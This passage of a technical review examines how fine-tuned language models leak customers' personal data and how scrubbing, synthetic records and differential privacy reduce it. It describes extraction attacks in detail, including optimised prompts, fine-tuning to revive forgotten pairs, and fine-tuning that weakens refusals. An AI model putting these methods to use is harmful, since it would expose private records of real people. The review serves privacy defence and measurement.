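Someone who holds the model's weights can search for prompts that extract private data better than a plain question does. Zhu and Tran (2025), in *GEP*, tested this on a medical chatbot with only 347 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on about 100,000 online consultations and attached invented names to 1,000 of them. In one version of the data, a fixed sentence gave the person's name and symptom. In the other, they rewrote the patient's message in the third person, so the wording varied as it would in real records.

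The attacker knew a person's name and wanted their symptom. Plain questions recovered at most 0.22% of the symptoms from the fixed sentences. Prompts optimised with the model's gradients recovered up to 9.07%, but computing gradients requires access to the weights. For the sentences with varied wording, the attacker needed 500 of the real name-and-symptom pairs to find a general prompt. This prompt recovered up to 4.53% of the other 500, or about 23 people's symptoms.

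These rates probably overstate what a real attacker would learn. In the fixed-sentence test, the software tried up to 140 versions of the prompt for each person and stopped when the correct symptom appeared. A real attacker wouldn't know which reply to believe. Some symptoms, such as abdominal pain, were also common in the data, and Zhu and Tran didn't report how often the attack gave the "right" symptom for a name the model had never seen. Still, the study shows that a chatbot can retain private data even when a few questions fail to reveal it.

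### Bringing back forgotten details with more training

If the internet provider fine-tunes a model on tickets in January and on product manuals in June, the model will partly forget the tickets, and an extraction test in July may find few phone numbers. But further training can make some of the ticket data recoverable again.

*The Janus Interface* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack that uses fine-tuning to recover data from a model's earlier training. The attacker needs a few real pairs from that data, such as names with their email addresses, and permission to fine-tune the model. After training on these pairs, the model becomes better at completing other pairs that the attacker doesn't have.

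To see why this works, the researchers trained GPT-2 models on private data and then on other tasks until the models could no longer answer questions about that data. The models' internal representations of the name-and-address pairs had changed little except in the last layer. Fine-tuning on a few real pairs moved the last layer back toward its earlier state, which helped the models recall other pairs of the same kind.

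With 30 real pairs, the largest GPT-2 model's recovery of Enron email addresses rose from 0.11% to 35.19%. Most of these addresses follow a pattern based on the person's name, which the model can learn from 30 examples. For addresses outside Enron's own domain, recovery rose only from 0.19% to 3.71%. The model's recovery of social security numbers in a separate dataset rose from 0.06% to 2.08%. That is only about 34 numbers, but nobody could work them out from a username, so they are better evidence that the model recovered memorized data than the Enron addresses are.

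The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's interface on just ten pairs. It then gave the right address for 69.9% of the Enron names they tested, while prompts designed to bypass its safety training recovered none. Pattern learning could explain much of this result too, and the researchers had no version of GPT-3.5 trained without the Enron emails for comparison. Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned through Microsoft's Azure service for less than $20, got no addresses right. Chen, Yan and colleagues suggest that Meta had left the Enron emails out of the model's training data.

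*Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing comparison and removes the need for real private examples. The attacker knows what kind of pair to look for and what an answer looks like. The model generates candidate answers, the software keeps the 50 to which the model assigns the highest probability, and the attacker trains a LoRA adapter on them.

It may seem odd that a model can recover facts by training on its own guesses, many of them wrong. The explanation is that a training step changes weights that many answers share. For a small step,

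> change in loss on the secrets ≈ −η × (g_S · g_T)

where η is the learning rate, g_S is the gradient of the loss on the training examples and g_T is its gradient on the secrets. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the loss on the secrets falls, even if none of the secrets is among the examples.

The researchers trained six models on 3,000 name-and-email pairs derived from the Enron emails, and then on encyclopedia text to make the models forget some of the pairs. Afterward, they tested 100 of the pairs.

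| Model | Recovered before the attack | After training on its own guesses | After training on 50 real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 23% | 40.3% | 46.3% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 42% | 63.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 55% | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| OPT 1.3B | 21% | 30.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52% | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 40% | 53.3% | No matched test |

Recovery rose by 6 to 21 percentage points. To check that the models weren't just learning to guess, Li and colleagues applied the add-ons trained for GPT-2 Medium to a matching model that had never seen the 100 pairs. That model got 13% right with or without the add-ons. Some addresses are therefore easy to guess from the name, but the lack of any gain is strong evidence that the 21-point rise depended on what the first model had seen earlier.

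In another test, the attacker used only invented names in the generated examples, which contained none of the correct addresses. Recovery still rose by 15.3 points on GPT-2 Medium and 14.0 on GPT-2 Large.

The attack has clear limits. The researchers derived each name from its email address, so the two always resembled each other. When they paired names with random addresses instead, GPT-2 Medium recovered 1% before and after the attack. An earlier version of the method, tested on addresses outside Enron's domain, barely helped either (46.0% before, 46.7% after). A phone number or an account number is much more like a random address than like jane.doe@enron.com, so this attack would probably not recover Marta Quill's number. The attack also added almost nothing after researchers had deliberately made the model unlearn the pairs. The study relied on one main benchmark and on models of no more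 than 4 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning can also make commercial models reveal more of their earlier training data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek reproduced several times as much text from the novel *Gone Girl* as they had before fine-tuning. In the ChatGPT experiment, the fine-tuning aimed to weaken the training that normally stops the model from reciting text, not to restore text it had forgotten. Newspaper articles and popular novels may also appear many times in pretraining data, unlike a support ticket.

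All of these attacks require the attacker to be able to train the fine-tuned model. A contractor with a copy of the weights can do this, but a customer using the provider's support chat can't. A low leak rate is therefore reassuring only about people who can't train the model further.

### How closely the tests match a deployed service

Apart from the GPT-3 study, the attacks on fine-tuning data in this section relied on token probabilities or the model's weights. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) criticizes many extraction methods for needing probabilities or control over decoding that commercial services hide. According to *Spore* (2026), however, many APIs will return the most likely tokens at each step with their probabilities. Both can be true because access varies between products.

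Some methods still work with partial access. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed Google model, on their medical conversations and attacked it through the API, knowing only each person's name. The API returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step but didn't score answers the attacker supplied, so they had to drop COVA's correction for common answers.

| | Base model | Fine-tuned |
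|---|---|---|
| City, 5 guesses | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| City, 50 guesses | 2.9% | 8.1% |
| Email, 5 guesses | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Email, 50 guesses | 5.5% | 13.2% |

These are the most relevant published figures here for a company that uses a hosted fine-tuning service, and they show that hiding the weights doesn't prevent leakage. But the researchers didn't test Gemini for leaks of phone numbers, account numbers or dates of birth, and they again didn't compare the results with those for people left out of training.

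Query limits would make this attack much slower. In its standard form, COVA can keep hundreds of partial answers at a time, and the model has to process each one separately to predict the next token. Guessing a single email address could therefore take more than a thousand queries. At 50 messages a day, that would take about three weeks, while someone with an unrestricted API account could finish in minutes.

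An attacker in a chat also has less control over the prompt. COVA's standard prompt is an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, but chat software usually adds hidden instructions and a label marking the start of the reply. Zhu and Tran suggest that their plain questions recovered so little partly because such a label separated each question from the words that had followed it in training.

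In other ways, a deployed service may be more exposed than these tests suggest. If a company trains on whatever its customers write, an attacker can contribute training data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies an attacker who adds 100 records to 5,040 ordinary ones so that the finished model reveals more of the ordinary records. The study used mathematics and coding data, so it doesn't show how many personal details a similar attack on support tickets would expose.

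Public evidence about proprietary models is thin. Researchers have shown that GPT-3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash can output personal details from their fine-tuning data, and that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo made it better at producing Enron addresses. But the researchers did the fine-tuning themselves, using old public emails or data about invented people. None of them attacked a deployed chatbot that a company had trained on its own customers' records. Providers may also keep their training methods private, as OpenAI did with the service that Sun and colleagues tested, so a company can't assume that results for an open model apply to a hosted one.

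A company can fill much of this gap for its own model. It has the records, so it can check which outputs are real. It can also leave a random group of customers out of training and measure how often the model produces their details anyway. It should run the attack once through the interface its customers use and again with the fullest access that any employee or contractor has.

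## Does removing personal details before training work?

A model can't memorize a phone number that never appeared in its training data. Companies therefore often use software to find personal details in their records and delete or replace them before training. This works well for details with a fixed format, such as email addresses, but less well for places and unusual names. It also does little to protect customers who can be identified from the rest of a support ticket.

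### How scrubbing software works

Scrubbing usually starts with pattern rules. A rule for American phone numbers might look for ten digits in groups of three, three and four, which would catch the 617-555-0148 in Marta Quill's ticket. An email address is easy to recognise from its format, but eight digits in a row could be a bank account, order or router serial number. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) explains that rule-based software also checks for confirming words, such as "bank", near ambiguous numbers.

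No set of rules can cover every name, so the next step uses a trained model to label each word as part of a person's name, a place and so on, based on the word and its context. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source scrubbing tool, combines the two steps, and *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes it as current practice in companies. Some newer tools use a single trained model instead. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues describe a free one that can run on a laptop in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026). It chooses the labels for a whole passage together, which makes it less likely to mask only half of a name.

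The software then deletes each detail or puts something in its place:

| Replacement | Marta Quill's ticket afterward | What the model can still learn | What it can't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "Customer: . Please call back on ." | The fault and the advice | That a name and number belong there |
| Type label | "Customer: [NAME]. Please call back on [PHONE]." | Where such details belong | Which mentions refer to the same person |
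| Numbered label | "Customer: [NAME-1]. Please call back on [PHONE-1]." | Who is who | What names and numbers look like |
| Consistent fake value | "Customer: Dana Holt. Please call back on 617-555-0193." | All of these | Her real details |

Replacing names consistently matters most when a ticket mentions several people. If the software turns both Marta Quill and the engineer who visited her into "[NAME]", the ticket no longer shows which of them restarted the router. To be consistent, the software has to match different mentions of the same person. The pipeline in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) ignores capitalisation, so "John Smith" and "john smith" get the same fake name, but "J. Smith" would probably get a different one.

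Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues compared these replacements on long reasoning problems in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with numbered labels, 0.58 with type labels and 0.52 when a single marker replaced every detail. They changed only the prompts, though. A model fine-tuned on scrubbed records could adapt to the labels, so the differences might be smaller.

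Using the same fake name for a customer throughout the data also weakens privacy. If Marta Quill is "Dana Holt" in all ten of her tickets, someone who extracts several of them can combine their details. The company can avoid this by choosing a new fake name for each ticket, which should make the model little less useful unless it has to follow a customer's history.

### What 98% recall leaves behind

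A detector's recall is the share of personal details that it finds. Suppose the internet provider's tickets contain 200,000 mentions of such details and its detector has a recall of 98%. The detector misses 4,000 mentions, which stay in the training data. If the errors are independent, the chance that it catches all ten mentions of one customer's details is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of customers with ten mentions have at least one left in the data. With 20,000 such customers, that is about 3,660 people.

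A detector that misses a surname in one ticket is likely to miss it in the next, so real errors aren't independent. In the extreme case, it would find every mention of 98% of customers and no mention of the other 2%. Recall would still be 98%, but the 4,000 remaining mentions would belong to 400 people, with ten each. Fewer people would be at risk, but their risk would be much higher because repeated details leak more easily.

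The type of replacement also affects how useful the missed names are to an attacker. If the company uses type labels, every customer name left in the tickets is real. If it uses realistic fakes, only about one name in 50 is real, and an attacker who extracts a name can't tell whether it is real without checking it elsewhere.

### Which details detectors miss

A trained detector is better at recognising names like those in its training data. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names, initials and regional naming conventions, and may do worse on non-English text and non-Latin scripts. The 400 customers in the extreme case would therefore probably include many people who have unusual names or write in a minority language. A rare name also identifies its owner more precisely than "John Smith" does, so the names that detectors miss may be some of the most revealing.

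Customers' spelling and punctuation cause errors too. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) tested detectors on 100 tidy examples and 560 messy ones, which contained typos, shorthand, run-on sentences or a mixture of languages. The table gives the recall of Presidio and of Qwen2.5 3B, a small language model prompted to list the personal details.

| Detail | Presidio, tidy | Presidio, messy | Qwen, tidy | Qwen, messy |
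|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's name | 96.7% | 95.1% | 73.3% | 77.7% |
| Location | 72.5% | 45.7% | 93.8% | 47.1% |
| Email address | 100% | 95.2% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Phone number | 80.0% | 76.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card number | 90.0% | 70.0% | 100% | 54.3% |
| US social security number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.2% |

Many of the missed locations were invented towns such as "Kellieborough", which could not have been in any detector's training data. The low figure for credit cards is less worrying than it looks, because Qwen often labelled them as social security numbers. That counts as an error here, but a scrubber would still have removed them. However, Zafar and Nowaczyk counted a detail as found if the detector marked any part of it, so a scrubber could leave half of an address in place. They also generated the messy examples from 56 templates, so the examples are less varied than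 text from real customers.

Furukawa and Oprea ran Presidio on their medical and legal conversations and got similar results. Counting details masked under the wrong label, Presidio masked all the email addresses, 99% of phone numbers and nearly all names, but only 62% of locations. It masked every date of birth, but did so by masking almost anything that resembled a date, including medication quantities. Only 13% of what it labelled as dates was personal details.

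Some benchmarks report far worse results. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test, Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive details, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio found only 2% of details that the text gave in part. *PIIBench* (2026) pooled several datasets and tested eight systems. Presidio scored highest, with an F1 of 0.14. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of masked text that is personal), and a perfect score is 1.

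Part of the problem is that datasets use different definitions of a personal detail. Hsu and Berlin relabelled a popular benchmark using a single set of definitions. In five categories, including passport and credit card numbers, between 59% and 86% of the labelled details appeared only in the original labels. One was the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which was labelled a passport number although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. A detector may therefore score low because it uses a different definition from the benchmark's. To find out how many details its scrubber misses, a company has to label a sample of its own tickets.

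Those labels can also improve the detector. In *CAPID* (2026), fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for the task raised its F1 score from 0.48 to 0.96. Hsu and Berlin cite an analysis in which a much older model outperformed Privacy Filter after training on 100 to 1,000 labelled examples, depending on the subject.

### Lukas and colleagues' test of GPT-2

In 2023, Lukas, Salem and colleagues published the best-known measurement of how scrubbing affects leakage, *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on three datasets: 118,161 passages from cases at the European Court of Human Rights, a large sample of Enron emails, and 78,794 Yelp reviews of health facilities. Names appeared in about 24% of the court passages, 81% of the emails and 55% of the reviews.

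The researchers scrubbed the data with Presidio and a second name detector, Flair, replacing every detail in 21 categories with the same mask. They also trained models with differential privacy, which leaves the names in the data. They then tried three attacks:

- For extraction, they sampled about 4 million tokens from the model without a prompt and collected the names. They excluded any name that also turned up in a larger sample from the public version of GPT-2.
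- For reconstruction, the attacker had a training passage with its personal details masked and had to work out a missing name.
- For inference, the attacker also had a list of 100 names that included the right one.

These were the results for the court cases with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters:

| | Unprotected | Scrubbed | DP (ε = 8) | Scrubbed and DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training names extracted | 23% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
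| Share of extracted names that were in the data | 30% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Names reconstructed | 18% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Right name chosen from 100 | 70% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| Membership inference AUC | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 9 | 16 | 14 | 16 |

The unprotected model leaked less on the other datasets. Extraction recovered 7.2% of the names in the emails and 13.6% of those in the reviews. Differential privacy reduced these rates to 2.3% and 6.5%. An attacker choosing from 100 candidates picked the right name 50.5% of the time for the emails and 28.3% for the reviews, compared with about 4% for both with differential privacy.

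The zeros for scrubbing follow partly from the method, because Lukas and colleagues used the same detectors to scrub the data and to look for names in the output. If the detectors overlooked "Quill" in the training data, they would probably overlook it in the output too. The zeros therefore show that the model didn't leak names the detectors could recognise, but they are weak evidence about names the detectors missed. The researchers acknowledge this and conclude that scrubbing can't fully prevent leaks. They cite earlier work in which a detector found 97% of the names and 80% of the care unit numbers in clinical notes.

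Scrubbing was much less effective against membership inference, lowering the AUC only from 0.96 to 0.82. The masked text was still distinctive enough to recognise. Removing the employee's name from the letter in the earlier HIV clinic example might therefore not help much.

Scrubbing made the model's predictions worse overall, raising perplexity from 9 to 16. Most of that increase seems to come from not predicting personal details, which is the point of scrubbing. When the researchers masked the personal details that the unprotected model generated, its perplexity rose to 14. Only the remaining gap between 14 and 16 suggests that the scrubbed model learned the other text less well.

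### A customer-support assistant

Choudhari and Singh's 2026 study, *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, is closer to what companies do now. They fine-tuned open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of real messages from booking support. They trained each model in three ways: with personal details removed, with them left in, and with them left in but the speakers' roles swapped.

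They then tested the models on prompts unrelated to bookings. One set was SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests that a model should refuse, and the other was a set of philosophical questions. The average rate of strong refusals to the harmful requests fell from 42.6% before fine-tuning to below 10% afterward. The damage was greatest when the training data contained personal details, and more than a tenth of those models' responses were harmful and also leaked personal details.

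The philosophical questions had a similar effect. The fine-tuned models' answers often returned to bookings, and the models trained on personal details sometimes revealed identifiers unrelated to the question. Swapping the roles reduced the leakage somewhat but didn't reliably restore the refusals.

These leaks are more worrying than those in most extraction tests, because the person asking needed neither a training record nor a customer's name. Choudhari and Singh conclude that thorough scrubbing is a safety measure as well as a legal requirement. Their results support this for leaks, but less clearly for refusals. Fine-tuning weakened refusals in general, and personal details weakened them further. A company that scrubs its data would still need another way to restore the model's refusals.

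Neither test measures how well the models handled bookings, so they don't show how scrubbing affects a support assistant's performance. The models may also have invented some of the leaked details rather than memorized them.

### What scrubbing costs the task

Furukawa and Oprea measured how much removing personal details reduced performance on tasks like those of a support assistant. They fine-tuned the same model on the original conversations and on versions scrubbed with Presidio, which replaces each detail with a label for its type.

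| | Medical, original | Medical, scrubbed | Legal, original | Legal, scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 2.37 | 2.47 | 2.25 | 2.37 |
| Similarity in meaning to the reference reply | 0.720 | 0.716 | 0.746 | 0.735 |
| Replies without leftover labels, on tasks that need personal details | 100% | 64.3% | 100% | 84.8% |

The first two rows show little harm. The last row covers requests such as finding a clinic near the user's home or writing an email to a doctor that includes the user's date of birth and phone number. The model had these details in its prompt, but it had learned from the scrubbed data to write labels in their place. More than a third of its medical replies contained text like "PERSON" where a name belonged. Training on realistic fake values might avoid this problem, since the training data would contain no labels.

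Masking too much can also remove what the model is supposed to learn from. On transcripts of mathematics lessons, *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found that Presidio caught 74.7% of the personal details, but only 25.4% of what it masked was personal. Much of the rest was mathematical notation. A similar problem would arise if the scrubber hid the amounts from an assistant that handles billing disputes, or the doses from one that explains prescriptions.

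Removing personal details seems to do the most harm on tasks that involve looking up facts. When Deußer and colleagues masked names, places and other details in the prompts, GPT-4o mini's score on a test of answering from retrieved documents fell from 0.80 to 0.32. On medical exam questions it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Some of the drop came from over-masking, since their tool even replaced "Earth" and "Sun" in a question about eclipses. They also cite a study in which replacing personal details before training had almost no effect on a Swedish clinical model's performance on later tasks. A model that sorts tickets by topic may therefore lose very little from scrubbing, while one that writes to customers or looks up their orders could lose a lot.

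### Recognising a customer from what remains

Removing every name and number can still leave enough detail to identify someone. Lukas and colleagues distinguish direct identifiers, such as a phone number, from quasi-identifiers, which identify a person only in combination. They cite earlier estimates that gender, date of birth and postcode together identify between 63% and 87% of the US population.

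Support tickets contain less standard combinations of identifying details. Suppose a scrubbed ticket still gives the date and the town, and describes a router that interferes with a home dialysis machine. If the provider has 4,000 customers in that town and one customer in 1,000 reports a problem with medical equipment each year (these figures are invented), it receives about four such reports a year from the town, or 0.08 a week. A neighbour who knows about the dialysis machine can be fairly sure whose ticket it is, and can then learn whatever else it contains, such as a missed payment.

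The company could make the details less precise. If the ticket gave only the month and a region with 200,000 customers, about 17 reports would match it. But someone has to decide which details to change, and the most revealing one here is the complaint itself, which the model needs in order to learn how to solve it. Scrubbers also tend to miss the town. Location was the type of detail that Presidio missed most often in both tests above.

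Matching such clues to people used to take patience, which protected most customers, but language models may remove that protection. Furukawa and Oprea cite work by Lermen and colleagues showing that language models can find identifying clues in large collections of text and use them to work out who wrote it. The work doesn't show how many of a company's customers someone could identify from a fine-tuned model, because the model would also have to reproduce enough of the right ticket. Still, removing names is not enough to call the records anonymous, and de Bourcy and colleagues warn against treating Privacy Filter as a guarantee of anonymity.

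### Training on synthetic records

A company can replace its records entirely with artificial ones instead of masking parts of them. How well this protects customers depends on how the company makes the artificial records. It can have a language model rewrite each real ticket, or it can fine-tune a generator on the real tickets and have it write new ones. Like any other fine-tuned model, the generator can memorize Marta Quill's number and copy it into an artificial ticket. The company's final model can then memorize the number from that ticket.

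If the company trains the generator with differential privacy, the privacy guarantee covers every ticket the generator produces and any model trained only on those tickets, because later processing can't weaken the guarantee. Rewritten tickets and tickets from a generator trained without differential privacy have no such guarantee, so the company has to test for leaks.

In *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) compared rewriting with scrubbing and differentially private training. They added 100 canary records to 5,000 artificial medical records. Each canary described an invented patient taking a drug with a made-up name, such as "Mabsartinib", and appeared between one and 64 times. They then fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5 4B and gpt-oss-20b, on each version of the data.

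The researchers measured leakage by how well the model predicted the drug's name, both from the text before it in the record and in answer to a question about the patient. They measured usefulness by how well the model predicted unseen records and the last drug in each one.

| Method | Leakage of the made-up drugs | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the original records | High | Best |
| Scrubbing with Privacy Filter | About as high | No clear gain to offset the leakage |
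| Training with DP (ε = 8) | Low, even at 64 copies | Substantially worse |
| Plain rewriting | In between | In between |
| Rewriting with instructions to replace rare details | Low with the best rewriter, even at 64 copies | Slightly worse than the original records |

Scrubbing did badly because Privacy Filter left in the drug's name, which is not a personal detail in the usual sense. The test shows that a model can memorize a rare fact about a patient from a scrubbed record, and that kind of fact could identify someone. The test did not measure how well scrubbing protects names and phone numbers.

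On gpt-oss-20b, scrubbing ranked slightly below no protection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that replacing details with standard labels makes records more alike and the remaining text easier to learn, though they didn't see this consistently. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports a related effect in which researchers removed some email addresses from the training data, retrained the model, and could then extract other addresses that had not come out before. A company should therefore test whether a model trained on scrubbed data reveals the remaining details, rather than assume they are as safe as they were before scrubbing.

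Plain rewriting kept the patient's name, address and made-up drug because the model was instructed to preserve every medical fact. When instructed to replace rare details, the model replaced all three. Stronger rewriters generally leaked less. GPT-5.5 did best on privacy, but using a commercial model means sending the provider every private record.

Replacing rare details also makes some of the training data false. In the paper's example, a patient with high blood pressure and tooth decay ends up taking imatinib, a leukaemia drug. A few such errors may not matter in router tickets, but they could in a model that advises doctors, and the usefulness tests might not detect them. Inspecting the rewritten records doesn't solve this either. When Zhao and colleagues had a strong language model grade the rewrites, its privacy scores correlated strongly with measured leakage (0.89). But its quality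 scores correlated negatively with the fine-tuned model's usefulness (−0.64), so the rewrites it rated highest tended to produce worse models.

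## What does differential privacy promise a customer?

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much a record can change the trained model, whatever the record contains. It therefore covers a rare drug or a home dialysis machine as well as a phone number, while scrubbing protects only the details that software recognises as private. How well DP protects Marta Quill depends on how strict a limit the company chooses, and on whether the limit applies to one of her tickets or to all ten.

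### The definition

Take two versions of the internet provider's dataset that are identical except that D contains ticket 20417 and D′ doesn't. A training algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of datasets that differ by one record and every set S of possible trained models,

> Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. The probabilities come from randomness that the algorithm deliberately adds to training.

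S can be any outcome someone might care about, such as "the model outputs 0148 when prompted with the rest of the ticket". Suppose training without her ticket would produce such a model one time in 10,000, by luck. The probability that training with her ticket produces one is then at most e^ε times that, plus δ. This limit grows quickly with ε, from about 0.03% at ε = 1 to 1.5% at ε = 5 and 30% at ε = 8.

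The definition also limits membership inference. In *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) give the maximum accuracy for an attacker who starts with even odds as e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1), ignoring δ. That is 73% at ε = 1 and 99.3% at ε = 5, which is hardly a limit. Many developers still aim only for an ε of 10 or less, an informal target that Swanberg and colleagues also mention. Real attacks usually do much worse than the maximum, but this has to be measured because differential privacy doesn't guarantee it.

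The δ term allows rare failures. An algorithm that published each ticket in full with probability δ and otherwise revealed nothing would satisfy the definition. With 10,000 tickets and a δ of one in 10,000, it would publish one ticket on average. Developers therefore set δ well below one divided by the number of people in the data, as *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

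Two properties make the guarantee practical. First, nothing anyone does with the finished model can weaken the guarantee unless they use the private records again. It therefore covers an attacker who holds the weights, including one who trains the model further to recover forgotten details. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that this is more protection than a company needs if outsiders see only the model's replies, and that it requires extra noise. That objection is fair for a hosted chatbot, but weights can leak or be shared with a contractor.

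Privacy losses from repeated use of the same data also add up in a known way. If the provider trains a new model on the same tickets every month for a year, each with ε = 1, the simplest calculation gives a total of ε = 12 for someone who sees all twelve models.

### One step of DP-SGD

In ordinary training, the software computes a gradient for a batch of records and uses it to adjust the model's weights. The gradient has one number per weight, which gives the direction and strength of that weight's adjustment. DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for each record, limits its length and adds random noise to the sum of these gradients.

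Suppose a model has only two weights, currently 0.5 and 0.2, and the batch contains four tickets. The maximum length, called the clipping norm C, is 1.

| Ticket | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow downloads | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Late invoice | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.54 | (0.5, −0.2) |
| House move | (−0.4, 0.1) | 0.41 | (−0.4, 0.1) |
| Marta Quill's router | (6, 8) | 10 | (0.6, 0.8) |

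Marta Quill's gradient is long, perhaps because the model assigned a low probability to her phone number. The software multiplies it by C ÷ length, or 1/10, which shortens it without changing its direction. The other three gradients are already within the limit C, so the software leaves them unchanged.

The clipped gradients add up to (1.0, 1.1). The software then adds random noise to each number, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier. With σ = 1, the draws might be −0.7 and 0.4, giving (0.3, 1.5). Dividing by the batch size gives (0.075, 0.375). With a learning rate of 0.1, the software subtracts a tenth of this from the weights, which become 0.4925 and 0.1625.

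Without her ticket, the total before noise would have been (0.4, 0.3), exactly one unit away from the total with it. No ticket can move the total further than that, and the noise is typically about that large. Someone who saw the noisy total of (0.3, 1.5) couldn't tell with any confidence whether her ticket was included.

With the same σ, the total for a batch of 1,000 tickets would contain the same amount of noise. A lesson that hundreds of tickets share, such as how to restart a router, adds up to a signal far larger than the noise. The push toward 0148 comes from only one ticket, so the noise mostly hides it.

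A model trains for hundreds or thousands of steps, and each step reveals a little about the data. Random batches help because a ticket contributes nothing to the steps that leave it out. If each batch contains 1% of the tickets, hers is used in about one step in a hundred. Software called a privacy accountant combines the privacy losses from all the steps. Usually the company picks ε, δ and the number of steps, and the accountant calculates how much noise each step needs.

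This calculation assumes that every batch is a fresh random draw, but much training software shuffles the records once and works through them in order. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) shuffled to save time in their experiments for *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*. They warn against reporting a guarantee for real private data on that basis, because shuffling can give weaker privacy than the calculation indicates. A company that reports ε = 5 should therefore be able to say how it drew its batches.

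### One ticket or fifty

The example above protects one ticket, as do most published results. But a customer's tickets have a lot in common, and Marta Quill's phone number is in all ten of hers. An attacker who can't tell whether any particular ticket was in the training data might still be able to tell that she was.

A guarantee for one record does imply a weaker one for several. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the standard group-privacy rule. If training is (ε, δ)-DP for one record, then for a customer with k records the parameters become

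> kε and δ × (e^(kε) − 1) ÷ (e^ε − 1)

With ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001, the settings in Noor and colleagues' main experiment, the rule gives:

| Records containing the secret | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 20 | More than 1 |

Any algorithm satisfies the inequality when δ is above 1, so under this rule the guarantee is meaningless from the fourth copy onward. The rule applies to every DP algorithm, and it overstates the privacy loss of DP-SGD. Charles and colleagues calculated that loss exactly and found that ε often grows roughly in proportion to the number of records, rather than exponentially as under the general rule.

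Even if ε grows only in proportion to the number of repetitions, it would rise from 5 to about 250 for the planted secrets that Noor and colleagues repeated fifty times, which is far too high to guarantee meaningful protection. They extracted none of those secrets from the models trained with DP, which is encouraging, but the guarantee was too weak to ensure that result.

### Protecting the whole customer

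In customer-level DP, which researchers usually call user-level DP, D and D′ differ by everything one customer contributed. A company can achieve customer-level DP in two ways.

A company can cap the number of tickets per customer and run ordinary DP-SGD with enough extra noise to cover that many tickets. Or it can draw customers at random for each batch, average the gradients of each customer's tickets, and clip the average. If two of Marta Quill's tickets have gradients of (6, 8) and (2, −2), their average is (4, 3), which has length 5. Clipping it to length 1 gives (0.8, 0.6), so she can move the total by at most one unit, however many tickets she wrote. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) applies the second method to Enron emails to choose the best mix of public training data.

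Both methods need more noise than protecting single tickets does. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) explains that this problem gets worse as models get larger. A few customers with huge numbers of tickets also make it hard to choose a cap, because a high cap adds noise to everyone's training and a low one discards most of what those customers wrote.

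Chua and colleagues compared the methods by fine-tuning the smallest GPT-2 model with LoRA on 240,173 Enron emails, treating each sender as a customer. The median sender had written two emails, and the busiest had written 5,049. The table shows perplexity, where lower is better.

| ε for each sender | Capped emails, extra noise | Random senders, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 |
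| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 |
| No DP | 19.53 | 18.64 |

The two methods perform about the same here, but both do much worse than training without DP. The gap includes the loss from DP itself and the further loss from protecting whole senders.

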